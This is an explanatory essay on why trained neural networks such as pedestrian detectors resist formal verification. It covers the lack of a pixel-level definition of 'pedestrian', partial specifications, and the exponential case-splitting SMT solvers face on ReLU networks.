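# Why learned programs resist formal verification: the missing definition of "pedestrian" and the limits of logical proof

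## What formal verification proves, and what a learned program is

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to prove that a program satisfies a stated property on every allowed input, whereas testing checks only the inputs that are run. In 1949 Alan Turing proved by hand that a small routine for the factorial function always halts and returns the right number. He proved a lemma for each instruction and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole routine. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) notes that program proofs today follow the same style. Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur developed program proof into a general method in the late 1960s. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that aircraft manufacturers now use tools that grew out of that work when they certify flight software.

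Researchers have since tried to apply formal verification to neural networks, including those that detect pedestrians in images from a car's camera. They face two separate obstacles, which are easiest to see by comparison with a case where verification works.

### A program with a complete proof

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. It usually has two parts: a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what must hold of its output. Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, an introduction to a notation for specifying C programs, describes the pair as a contract. The caller guarantees the precondition, and in exchange the program guarantees the postcondition. The tutorial's first example is a function that returns the larger of two integers:

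```
max(x, y):
    if x > y then return x
    else return y
```

Let r stand for the number that the function returns. There is no precondition, since any two integers will do. The postcondition has two clauses:

1. r ≥ x and r ≥ y;
2. r = x or r = y.

The proof follows the two branches of the program. If x > y, the program returns x, so r = x. This satisfies clause 2, and clause 1 holds because x ≥ x and x > y. If x ≤ y, the program returns y, so r = y. This also satisfies clause 2, and clause 1 holds because y ≥ x and y ≥ y. Every pair of integers falls under one of these two cases, so the postcondition holds for every input.

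That proof took a few lines. If x and y are 32-bit integers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need almost 600 years to check them all.

Suppose the programmer had typed < instead of >. On the input (1, 2), the program would return 1, which is smaller than 2, so clause 1 would fail. An allowed input on which the required property fails is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim that the program meets its specification. The precondition determines which inputs are allowed. Prevosto's function for the largest number in a sequence has the precondition that the sequence is not empty, so an empty sequence cannot be a counterexample.

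A proof of this kind is always relative to the specification. Without clause 2, a program that returns |x| + |y| would pass, since that sum is never smaller than x or y. It returns 5 for the inputs 3 and 2, yet the proof that it meets the shortened specification is valid. *Dafny Basics*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, describes a real case. An exam asked students for a program that takes a list and returns a sorted list. One student submitted a program that returns the list 1, 2, 3 whatever the input, and the examiners had to give full credit. A specification that constrains some of the behaviour and leaves the rest open is called a partial specification, and most specifications in practice are partial. Even the two clauses for max are partial on a strict reading, because they do not forbid the function to overwrite an unrelated variable.

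Engineers have applied the method to programs much larger than max. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. In March 2026 it qualified for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, the first time critical avionics software could earn certification credit from the use of a compiler.

Even so, a proof covers only what has been specified. About a tenth of the compiler's algorithms remain unverified, partly because, according to the CompCert manual, some phases have no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a correctness theorem about them. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, have found no functional defects in the verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009, but they still test it to check whether the specification matches what they meant. seL4's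 *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's premises, which include working hardware and the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code.

Nobody checks proofs of this size by hand, so the quality of the checking tool matters. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Many verifiers are sound but not complete. For example, suppose a verifier records only the smallest and largest value each quantity can have. If x and y lie between 0 and 10, it can prove that max returns a result r between 0 and 10. It cannot prove that r ≥ x, because the recorded ranges also allow r to be 3 while x is 8. It therefore warns of a possible error in a correct program, which is a false alarm. Some limitation of this kind is unavoidable. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, rules out any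 tool that decides automatically and correctly, for every program, whether the program meets its specification. Urban and Miné write that a toolmaker can give up full automation, coverage of all programs, or completeness, but they treat soundness as a requirement.

### Neural networks as programs

A feed-forward neural network is a function built from layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₘ. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant of its own called the bias:

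z = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₘxₘ

The neuron then applies a fixed function to z. In many networks this is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and no output feeds back into an earlier layer. The last layer often omits the ReLU. In a pedestrian detector, the first list holds the brightness values of the camera's pixels, and the last holds the network's prediction of what is in the picture and where.

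The lecture notes of Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, contain a network with three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂. The first term adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and nothing otherwise, so the total is the larger of the two numbers. A person chose these weights (1, −1 and 0) for a reason that readers can follow.

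Engineers normally get their weights another way. They collect examples of inputs with the desired outputs, measure how far the network's answers are from those outputs, and have an algorithm adjust all the weights in small steps so that the error shrinks. This is training. Bollig also gives a second network of the same shape as the first, with weights of the sort that training tends to leave behind. Its neurons compute

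h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

and its output is 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07. On (3, 2) it returns 3.049 and on (4, 9) it returns 9.026, so it looks like a rough version of max. On (4, 93) it returns 92.79. That is less than 93, which makes (4, 93) a counterexample to clause 1.

In one sense such a network is a program, because it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps that a computer carries out the same way each time. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "program" for a trained model. A feed-forward network is even simpler than many programs, since it has no loops and therefore always halts.

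A symbolic program consists of instructions over named quantities whose meaning its author chose. A learned program is a function whose weights came from training on examples, so no author chose what each part means. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data, with no human guidance on how to do the computation. The difference between the two kinds of program affects proofs. The proof about max had two cases because the program had two branches, and the programmer had put the branch at x > y because the answer changes there. Bollig's second network also has "branches", since each ReLU is either off or on. One of them, h₃, switches where x₁ = x₂. But h₂ switches where 1.13x₂ = 0.1x₁, and a prover has to take account of that line even though it has nothing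 to do with which number is larger.

### The standard question, and what P and Q are

Most tools for verifying networks answer questions of one form, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here f is the network and x ranges over all lists of numbers of the right length. The precondition P picks out the inputs of interest, and the postcondition Q is a condition on the output. When the requirement compares the output with the input, as the clauses for max do, Q must also refer to x. A counterexample is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The verifier either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

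The second network above is small enough to try this by hand. Let P(x) be the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The larger of two such numbers is at most 10, so a user who accepts a small error might choose as Q the condition that the output is at most 10.1. The property is false, because the network returns 10.853 on the input (10, 0). The inputs that break the property fill a triangle in one corner of the square of allowed inputs. The triangle covers about 0.28% of the square's area, so a tester drawing inputs at random would hit it roughly once in 360 tries.

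Relaxing Q to "the output is at most 11" makes the property true, and the proof is short. The lines at which the ReLUs switch cut the square into three triangles. Inside each triangle the output is a linear function of the inputs, so its largest value lies at a corner. The largest value at any of the five corners is 10.853, at (10, 0), so no input in the square gives a higher output.

### "Do not hit a pedestrian"

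A driver needs no explanation of the rule "do not hit a pedestrian". A verifier needs it in the form of a P and a Q. Girard-Satabin and colleagues split the rule into two requirements:

- every pedestrian is detected;
- every detected pedestrian is avoided.

If both hold, so does the rule. The two are very different to work with.

The requirement to avoid pedestrians can be written in terms of quantities that are already defined. The detector outputs a list of positions, and the rest of the car's software has to act on it. Suppose a pedestrian is listed d metres ahead, the car is moving at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second. The car then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a first attempt at a requirement is that v²/(2a) stays below d. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the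 stopping distance is 14 metres. The formula ignores reaction time and people who step sideways into the road, but an engineer can add terms for both. The result may be complicated, but it will still be a formula over speeds and distances.

Detection has no such starting point. The input x is an array of pixel values. P(x) would have to be true for exactly the arrays that show a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle, and Q would have to compare the detector's answer with the actual positions of the pedestrians in x. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the property with a question mark where the set of inputs should be and another on the condition to be checked. Dropping P would not help, because every array of pixel values is formally an image and nearly all of them are noise.

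Like the exam question about sorting, the detection requirement is only partial. A detector that reports a pedestrian at every point of every image satisfies the requirement, but it would keep the car from ever moving. The avoidance proof leaves a more dangerous gap because it covers only the pedestrians on the detector's list. A person the detector misses falls outside the proof's precondition, so the car can hit that person without violating any proved property.

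So the first obstacle is that P and Q are missing for detection. Any method of turning pixels into statements about people lacks this specification, whether it is a neural network or a program written by hand.

The second obstacle is the proof itself, which remains to be done once someone supplies a P and a Q. The three-neuron network had five corners to check, but a working network can have millions of weights. Because those weights are learned, they come with no branches or named quantities to suggest how a proof should go. The difficulty is more one of time than of principle. Bollig proves that an algorithm can settle every question of the standard form about a ReLU network, provided that linear inequalities over the inputs and outputs can express P and Q, but it may not finish in a useful time. Progress on this obstacle does little for the first, since even a much faster verifier would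 need a formula for "pedestrian". Finding a perfect formula would still leave the proof over all those weights to be done.

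## Why nobody can write down what a pedestrian is

The claim that nobody can specify pedestrian detection rests on a short argument. Researchers have given it in several versions, which come to this:

1. A proof that a detector finds every pedestrian needs a formula P(x) that is true of exactly those pixel arrays x that show a pedestrian.
2. Nobody knows a rule that yields such a formula.
3. If somebody had the formula and a computer could evaluate it, the computer could run it as the detector, and nobody would need to train a network.

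Premises 1 and 2 are enough to conclude that nobody today can state the detection requirement in terms of pixels, but not that nobody ever could. Premise 3 supports premise 2. Car makers train their detectors on large, expensive collections of labelled images, which they would hardly do if they had a formula.

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at Bosch and the inspection company TÜV SÜD, made an early version of this argument in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012). ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, expects engineers to refine each safety goal, step by step, into requirements precise enough to check. They argued that object recognition prevents this refinement, because nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes, and developers have only samples to work from. In *Towards Verified Artificial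 Intelligence* (2017), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. They thought such specifications hard to write, and "perhaps even impossible" where the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to match human responses.

### Rules about limbs and height

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to write parts of the formula. They treat the detector as a function f that takes an image x and returns yes or no. If x satisfies a sufficient condition, then f(x) must be yes. A necessary condition is one that x must satisfy whenever f(x) is yes. A condition that was both sufficient and necessary would be the formula P.

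Their sufficient condition is that the image shows an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall.

Lawmakers have had to define the word too. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, in the wording in force in January 2025, defines a pedestrian as a person who is "afoot" or who is using an electric personal assistive mobility device (such as a Segway) or a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. The definition also includes a person who operates a "self-propelled wheelchair", motorised tricycle or motorised quadricycle because a physical disability leaves them no other way to move about as a pedestrian.

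Five cases show how the rules compare.

| Case | Limbs rule (sufficient) | Height rule (necessary) | California code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a wheelchair | no verdict | no verdict | pedestrian; in a motorised chair, only with a disability |
| Person pushing a bicycle | pedestrian | no verdict | pedestrian |
| Mannequin in a shop window | pedestrian (wrong) | no verdict | not a pedestrian |
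| Reflection of someone walking | pedestrian (wrong) | no verdict | no person at that spot |
| Child half hidden by a parked car | no verdict | no verdict | pedestrian |

The limbs rule gives three verdicts, and two are wrong. The height rule gives none, because everything in the table is under 8 feet tall, as are dogs, litter bins and most parked cars. It can exclude buses and lamp posts, but it would also exclude Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who stood 8 feet 11 inches. Salay and Czarnecki write that both rules hold only with high likelihood. That may be good enough for many engineering purposes, but a verifier applies a formula without exceptions. A specification containing the limbs rule requires the detector to report the mannequin as a pedestrian, so a detector that correctly ignored the mannequin would fail verification.

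The legal definition handles every row, but only for a reader who already knows what is on the street. It sorts persons into pedestrians and others, and it leaves "person" undefined. It also depends partly on facts that a photograph doesn't show. Two people may sit in identical motorised wheelchairs, and only the one with a disability counts as a pedestrian. A European agreement on road traffic, published in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden), also uses speed, which a single still image doesn't show. Under that agreement, disabled people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians if they propel the chair themselves or move at walking pace.

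A car must not hit anyone in a wheelchair, whatever their legal status, so these legal distinctions hardly matter for driving. An engineer could drop the legal category and design the detector to find every human being on the road. That would settle the disputes over wheelchairs and bicycles, but the detector would still have to recognise a human being in an array of numbers.

### "Leg" needs a definition too

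Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in first-order logic, a formal language in which ∧ means "and" and ∃ means "there exist". With x for the image, it reads:

Ped(x) ≡ Object(x) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ x · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The last two clauses stop the same leg or arm from counting twice. The formula is looser than the sentence it translates, because the list inside "Connected" omits the head and no clause mentions a standing posture. An engineer could easily fix both omissions.

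The serious problem with the formula is that it defines a pedestrian in terms of Leg, Torso, Arm and Head, and nobody can specify those concepts either. A computer has only an image's pixel values, so to decide whether the image satisfies the formula, it needs a test for each of these words that works on pixel values. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem.

The specification of max had no such gap, because both letters in "r ≥ x" stand for numbers that the program already holds and can compare. An engineer could try to define "leg" as a thigh, a knee, a shin and a foot in sequence, but those four words need definitions too, and a long skirt hides everything except the foot. The engineer could instead look for an upright region about four times as long as it is wide. A computer can measure that, but table legs and young trees fit that description too. Each of these attempts ends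 in more undefined words or in a measurable condition that fits the wrong things, though there is no proof that every attempt must.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the general problem in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

The height rule uses a number, but a camera does not measure height. In a simple camera model, an object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. If an object 1 metre tall and 1 metre away covers 1,000 pixels, then a 2-metre man at 20 metres covers 100 pixels, and so does a 3-metre statue at 30 metres. A lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, would distinguish them. The software would still have to decide which measurements belong to one object, for instance when a child is riding on a parent's shoulders.

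Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing specifications in a language closer to images. They point to the deformable part model, which represents a body as a set of parts that can shift relative to one another. A computer can match this model against pixels, and people can read it. But developers train the model partly on examples, so what counts as a leg in an image still comes from data.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

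A familiar word can resist definition for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

Ambiguity is the easiest problem to fix, because the writer only has to choose one meaning. A word or phrase is ambiguous if it has separate meanings, like "self-propelled wheelchair" in the California code. In a medical catalogue it usually means a chair whose user pushes the wheels by hand, while in traffic law it means a chair with a motor.

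A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A person pushing a bicycle is on foot and a person riding one is not, but a person gliding along with one foot on a pedal is somewhere in between. Lawmakers can settle such cases by choosing a cutoff. The City of Portland, for example, counts a bicycle rider as a pedestrian if the wheels are less than 14 inches in diameter.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann added a third notion, open texture, in his 1945 essay "Verifiability". People apply the word "cat" without difficulty. But if a creature that looked and purred like a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, people could not tell from the existing rules for the word whether it was a cat. Someone could add a rule for giant cats, but other unforeseen cases would remain. Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness", and held that more accurate rules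 can remove vagueness but not open texture. He contrasted such words with terms in geometry, where giving the three sides of a triangle describes it completely.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used a similar example, a chair that vanishes and reappears. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami traces Waismann's idea to Wittgenstein and criticises Waismann for not properly separating what a word means from what anyone can find out. That separation is useful in the mannequin case, because everybody agrees that "pedestrian" does not apply to a mannequin and the only doubt is whether the figure in the window is a mannequin.

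Traffic law has milder examples of open texture than giant cats. In *Jermane v. Forfar*, decided before California's code defined "pedestrian", the judges of the state's Court of Appeal had a dictionary definition of the word as someone who travels on foot, but noted that the code used it more broadly and that courts had already held that a person pushing a cart remains a pedestrian. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949) defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot". Its present text, from a 2018 amendment, also includes people with a mobility disability who use a power-driven device. Lawmakers will presumably have to revise the definition as new devices appear.

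In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein looked for a feature that all games share and found none. Board games, ball games and solitaire resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested related ideas by experiment. People rated a robin as a much better example of a bird than a penguin. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis then asked people to list the attributes of twenty items in each of several categories, such as fruit and furniture. Few attributes, if any, belonged to all twenty items in a category, and the items that shared the most attributes with the others were the ones people rated most typical. Psychologists call the most typical members prototypes.

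All pedestrians are human beings, but a camera does not record that directly. In pictures they have only a family resemblance. A walking adult, a wheelchair user and a child whose head shows above a car bonnet may share no visible feature that distinguishes them from other objects. The limbs rule describes the prototype, so it works for a typical adult but gives a wrong answer or none in other cases. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that people also need examples.

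Open texture applies to any list of rules for "pedestrian", because no list can cover every future case, but it does not explain why the formula is missing. Everyone agrees that an adult crossing an empty street at noon, in full view of the camera, is a pedestrian. The case is neither borderline nor new, yet nobody can write a condition on pixel values that picks out the images of such scenes. The obstacle there is grounding, made worse by how differently people look from one image to the next, and it would remain even if we could foresee every future case.

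### Would a formula make learning unnecessary?

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) illustrate the third premise with a stop sign in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. To require that a car slow down for stop signs, an engineer would have to describe the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs in terms of pixels. They write that if this were possible, the engineer could build the detector from the description and would not need machine learning. Girard-Satabin and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect method of reading the number and positions of pedestrians from an image would already solve the original problem.

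Even a stop sign has no formula that defines it in terms of pixels. Traffic authorities specify its shape, colour and lettering exactly, but a real sign may be bent, covered in snow or half hidden behind a branch.

A specification can be much easier to state than to compute. A sorting program must output the same items it was given, in order, and this requirement includes no method for sorting. A programmer could implement it directly by trying every arrangement until one is in order, but 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, whereas a good sorting method needs fewer than a hundred comparisons. A network can therefore be useful even when its task has a precise specification. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, counts networks trained to sort among those that ordinary specifications fit, but describes tasks that mimic human perception as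 very hard, if not impossible, to specify.

A defender of the premise can answer that sorting is a poor comparison. A sorting specification relates an input to an output, and checking a proposed output is easier than finding one. Detection is a yes-or-no question about the input alone, so evaluating P(x) is the same as detecting a pedestrian.

That is right, but a yes-or-no question can also be easy to state and hard to compute. Consider whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every map, and 100 regions allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ colourings. A formula for pedestrians might be of this type:

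P(x) is true if some arrangement of people, objects and light, with at least one pedestrian in it, would produce the image x.

With an exact account of human bodies and of how a camera forms images, we could write the definition of "pedestrian" as a precise formula. The formula would be useless as a detector, because the computer would have to search through all possible arrangements, so learning would still be worthwhile.

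The premise is good evidence that nobody has a formula that is known to be right and that a computer could evaluate quickly, but it does not show that a correct formula is impossible. If every image has a correct answer, one must exist in a trivial sense. A camera with a million pixels and three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, can produce 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images. That number has more than seven million digits, but it is finite, so the complete list of images that show a pedestrian would be a correct formula, although nobody could write it down. People recognise pedestrians easily, which suggests that much shorter procedures exist too, though people make mistakes and cannot say how they do it.

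A trained detector is a formula over pixels that computers evaluate many times a second. It could serve as P if anyone knew it was correct. Checking the detector against itself would prove nothing, because the outputs would always match. Xie and colleagues propose using a second network as the definition instead. Salay and Czarnecki ask for more than a computable formula. They want a person who studies a specification to be able to understand the limits of the set it describes, and nobody can do that by reading millions of weights.

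### When the pixels do not settle the answer

Some images may have no correct answer, which the list of all pedestrian images did not allow for. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that two different objects can produce the same pattern of edges in a video signal, even when only one of them is an obstacle. They also describe a court case about an airbag whose designers had used a certain acceleration to represent an accident. A pothole caused the same acceleration, so the software opened the airbag, as its specification required, and this led to an accident.

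The same thing can happen with a camera. Suppose that a person standing still in a shop window and a mannequin in the same clothes produce the same pixel array x. P(x) has only one value. If it is true, the formula is wrong about the mannequin, and if it is false, the formula is wrong about the person. No formula can therefore be true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian.

This objection is to premise 1, which requires a set of images that does not exist. It strengthens the conclusion, but for a reason unrelated to the concept of a pedestrian. For example, "a statue exactly 3 metres tall" is a precise concept, but a single photograph may not distinguish such a statue from a smaller one closer to the camera.

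An engineer can respond by making the formula cautious, so that it is true whenever a pedestrian might be present. But someone might be standing behind any parked van, so a detector that met this requirement would report pedestrians on nearly every street. The engineer could instead require a report only when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds, say, 1 per cent, but would then have to specify how often each kind of scene occurs, which nobody can do exactly either.

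Better sensors help more. A few seconds of video may show that the person in the window moves, and lidar gives the distance to the statue. Spanfelner and colleagues expect a good choice of sensors to reduce such confusions but not eliminate them. A child crouching behind a car does not appear in the video or the lidar data. The remaining option is to state the requirement about the scene instead of the image, which means describing the scene mathematically.

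### Why a training set is not a specification

Developers do have a large collection of images that people have labelled. If the images are x₁, …, x_N and the labels are y₁, …, y_N, they could take this as the specification:

for every i from 1 to N, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ

One possible specification requires the detector to return the given label for each of its N training images. This specification is precise, it is stated in terms of pixels, and a computer can check it by running the detector N times. But it places no requirement on any other image. A program could store the training images, return the stored label for each, and answer "no pedestrian" to everything else. It would meet the specification but miss every pedestrian in a new image.

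Salay and Czarnecki point out that a specification is valuable because it constrains a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the problem with developers who fit a straight line to samples from a sine curve. For x between 0 and 0.3, the line y = x differs from sin x by less than 0.005, so it would fit samples from that range very well. But at x = 3 the line gives 3, while sin 3 is about 0.14.

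The people who are poorly represented in a detector's training data may be those who most need protection. Public driving datasets contain few wheelchair users, and in some, labelled adults outnumber labelled children by about a hundred to one. Conditions on the road can also change after training, making a once representative sample unrepresentative.

The labels depend on the same undefined concept. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which presents a lidar dataset of street scenes, includes its instructions for annotators in an appendix. They define a pedestrian as an individual "traveling on foot", including people walking or running. Annotators are to draw one box around a pedestrian and a stroller together, and to leave reflections unlabelled. One rule is not to label unclear objects, but another is to put them in an "unsure" category. The instructions don't mention wheelchairs, and the table for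 edge cases is empty apart from a heading. They probably work well enough because the annotators already know what a pedestrian is, but they contain almost nothing a verifier could use as a definition.

The missing specification affects testing as well as proof. Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. If engineers understand the program but have no specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot understand the program, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A trained pedestrian detector has both problems. Its developers can still test whether each neuron computes what it should, but, as Spanfelner and colleagues observe, such tests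 do not show whether the combination of neurons meets the safety goal.

### What a partial specification can still do

Developers can use a partial definition even if they never find a complete one. Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing the strongest partial specification available and combining it with requirements on the training data. The rules about limbs and height could be part of that specification if developers restricted them to cases where they hold.

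Another useful part is an invariant, a change to the image that should not alter the answer. If g is the change, the requirement is:

for every image x, f(g(x)) = f(x)

Salay and Czarnecki's examples include moving the image content one pixel to the right, changing the light and adding snow. These examples are useful because the engineer doesn't have to define "pedestrian", and only has to know that such changes don't affect whether someone is a pedestrian.

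But a detector can satisfy every invariant and still be wrong, for example by always answering "no". Invariants can also be too strict. Suppose an image is 1,920 pixels wide and each one-pixel shift fills the empty column on the left with black. After 1,920 shifts the whole image is black. If no single shift may change the answer, then f(x) must equal the answer for a black image, whatever x showed. Only a detector that gives the same answer to every image meets this requirement. Applying the rule only while the pedestrian remains in the frame would require knowing where the pedestrian is.

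Snow raises the problem of grounding again, because g has to be an actual function that adds snow to an image. Researchers have trained networks to do this, but a specification that relies on one is only as accurate as the snow the network generates. Rules about context also have exceptions. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, since the figure may be a mannequin. This rule would also exclude an employee dressing the mannequin, although that mistake may do little harm for a car on the road.

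Even imperfect rules have uses outside proofs. Developers can use them to generate extra training images, for instance by adding snow to labelled photographs. They can choose a network that suits the rule, such as a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image and so handles shifts in an object's position well. They can also check the detector's answers against the rules while the car is driving and treat a violation as a fault.

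The most convenient partial specifications for a proof avoid words like "snow" and "leg". An engineer can take one photograph that a person has already labelled and require the detector to give the same answer for every image whose pixel values differ from it by at most a small amount. This requirement, called local robustness, covers only images very close to that photograph. But it is a formula about numbers, with no words that still need to be defined in terms of pixels, so a verifier can try to prove it.

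## Theorem provers and constraint solvers applied to trained weights

Local robustness has a precise precondition P and postcondition Q, so only the proof is missing. Provers for human-written code rely on the structure the programmer gave it, but a trained network has very little such structure.

Consider the part of the car's software that runs after the detector. The detector has listed n pedestrians at distances d[0], …, d[n − 1], in metres, and this function finds the nearest one:

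```
nearest(d, n):
    m = d[0]
    i = 1
    while i < n:
        if d[i] < m then m = d[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

The precondition is n ≥ 1, and the postcondition is that the result is the smallest of the n distances. Since the list can have any length, a prover cannot check the loop one pass at a time. It instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is "m is the smallest of the first i distances". It holds at the start, when i = 1 and m = d[0]. Each pass compares m with the next distance, keeps the smaller and raises i by one, so the invariant still holds. The loop stops when i = n, and the invariant is then the postcondition.

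Types and function boundaries also shorten proofs. The type of i is "integer", so the proof doesn't have to cover i = 2.5. A proof about a braking function that calls `nearest` can use the postcondition of `nearest` without analyzing its loop. After the call, the programmer can write an assertion (a statement that must hold at that point in the program) that m is no larger than any distance on the list. Suppose the function brakes whenever the stopping distance v²/(2a) is at least m. If any listed pedestrian is within the stopping distance, then m is too, so the car brakes. This proof stays valid if someone rewrites `nearest`, provided the new version meets the same specification.

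A feed-forward network has no loops, so it needs no invariants. But in a fully connected network every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so a prover cannot isolate a part with its own contract. All the values have the same type, real number. Xie and colleagues based their notation on Hoare's logic for programs. It allows one assertion before the network and one after it, and treats the network as a single step.

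A prover could still write assertions between layers, such as "neuron 12 in layer 3 lies between 0 and 7.4". But nobody knows what neuron 12 stands for, so nobody can say which assertion would help. Training causes this, not the layered form. In the hand-built network for max, the first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if it doesn't. A person can assert that and build a proof on it. In Bollig's other network, one neuron computes ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), and no similar description comes to mind.

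An unreadable implementation also hinders engineers who check software by means other than proof. Salay and Czarnecki counted the verification methods in ISO 26262 and found that only about a quarter remain usable when the implementation is unreadable, even with a specification. Inspections and walkthroughs, for example, can't be used because they need a person who can follow the program. Salay and Czarnecki add that a reader who could follow a pedestrian classifier might spot bad logic even without a specification, since everyone is an expert on pedestrians.

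The count shows which methods engineers can apply. It doesn't show how many faults each method would find, or whether a computer can complete a proof that no person could follow. Automatic verifiers for neural networks attempt such proofs by treating the whole network as one large formula.

### A network as a formula

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied, that is, whether some choice of values makes it true. To use one on a network, an engineer introduces a variable h for the output of each neuron. If z is the neuron's weighted sum, the formula contains the clause

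(z > 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

The engineer uses "and" to join these clauses with the precondition P and the negation of the postcondition Q. Any values that satisfy the resulting formula include a counterexample. If no values satisfy it, the property holds for every allowed input.

Take a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is "if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1.5". The solver therefore looks for values that satisfy all of the following:

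- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- (x > 0 and h₁ = x) or (x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0)
- (−x > 0 and h₂ = −x) or (−x ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0)
- y = h₁ + h₂
- y > 1.5

Each "or" gives two possibilities, so there are four cases. A neuron is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

| h₁ | h₂ | What x must satisfy | Output | Can y exceed 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x > 0 and x < 0 | none | impossible case |
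| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 1 | y = x | no, y is at most 1 |
| off | on | −1 ≤ x < 0 | y = −x | no, y is at most 1 |
| off | off | x = 0 | y = 0 | no |

The first case contradicts itself, so the solver discards it. In each of the other three, the requirement y > 1.5 contradicts the remaining conditions. No values satisfy the formula, which proves the property. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the second case would have left values of x between 0.9 and 1, and the solver could have returned x = 0.95 as a counterexample. The split into cases is necessary here because bounding each neuron separately (h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1) shows only that y ≤ 2.

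The network computes |x|, the absolute value of x. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the same equations for its running example and describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true only when x is not negative. The mistake is harmless because the paper checks only inputs from 0 to 1, but it shows how easily people can misread even two neurons.

### Up to 2ⁿ cases

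Within one case, every ReLU is fixed as on or off, so the network is linear and the conditions form a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but each ReLU can double the number of cases, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ. Ten ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

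Many of these cases may be impossible, like the first row of the table. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a line in the plane, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions. That is few enough for a solver to check if it finds the regions directly. As the number of inputs grows, fewer combinations are ruled out. With at least as many inputs as ReLUs in the layer, all 2ⁿ combinations can occur, and a camera image has millions of inputs. Later layers add more switches inside each region.

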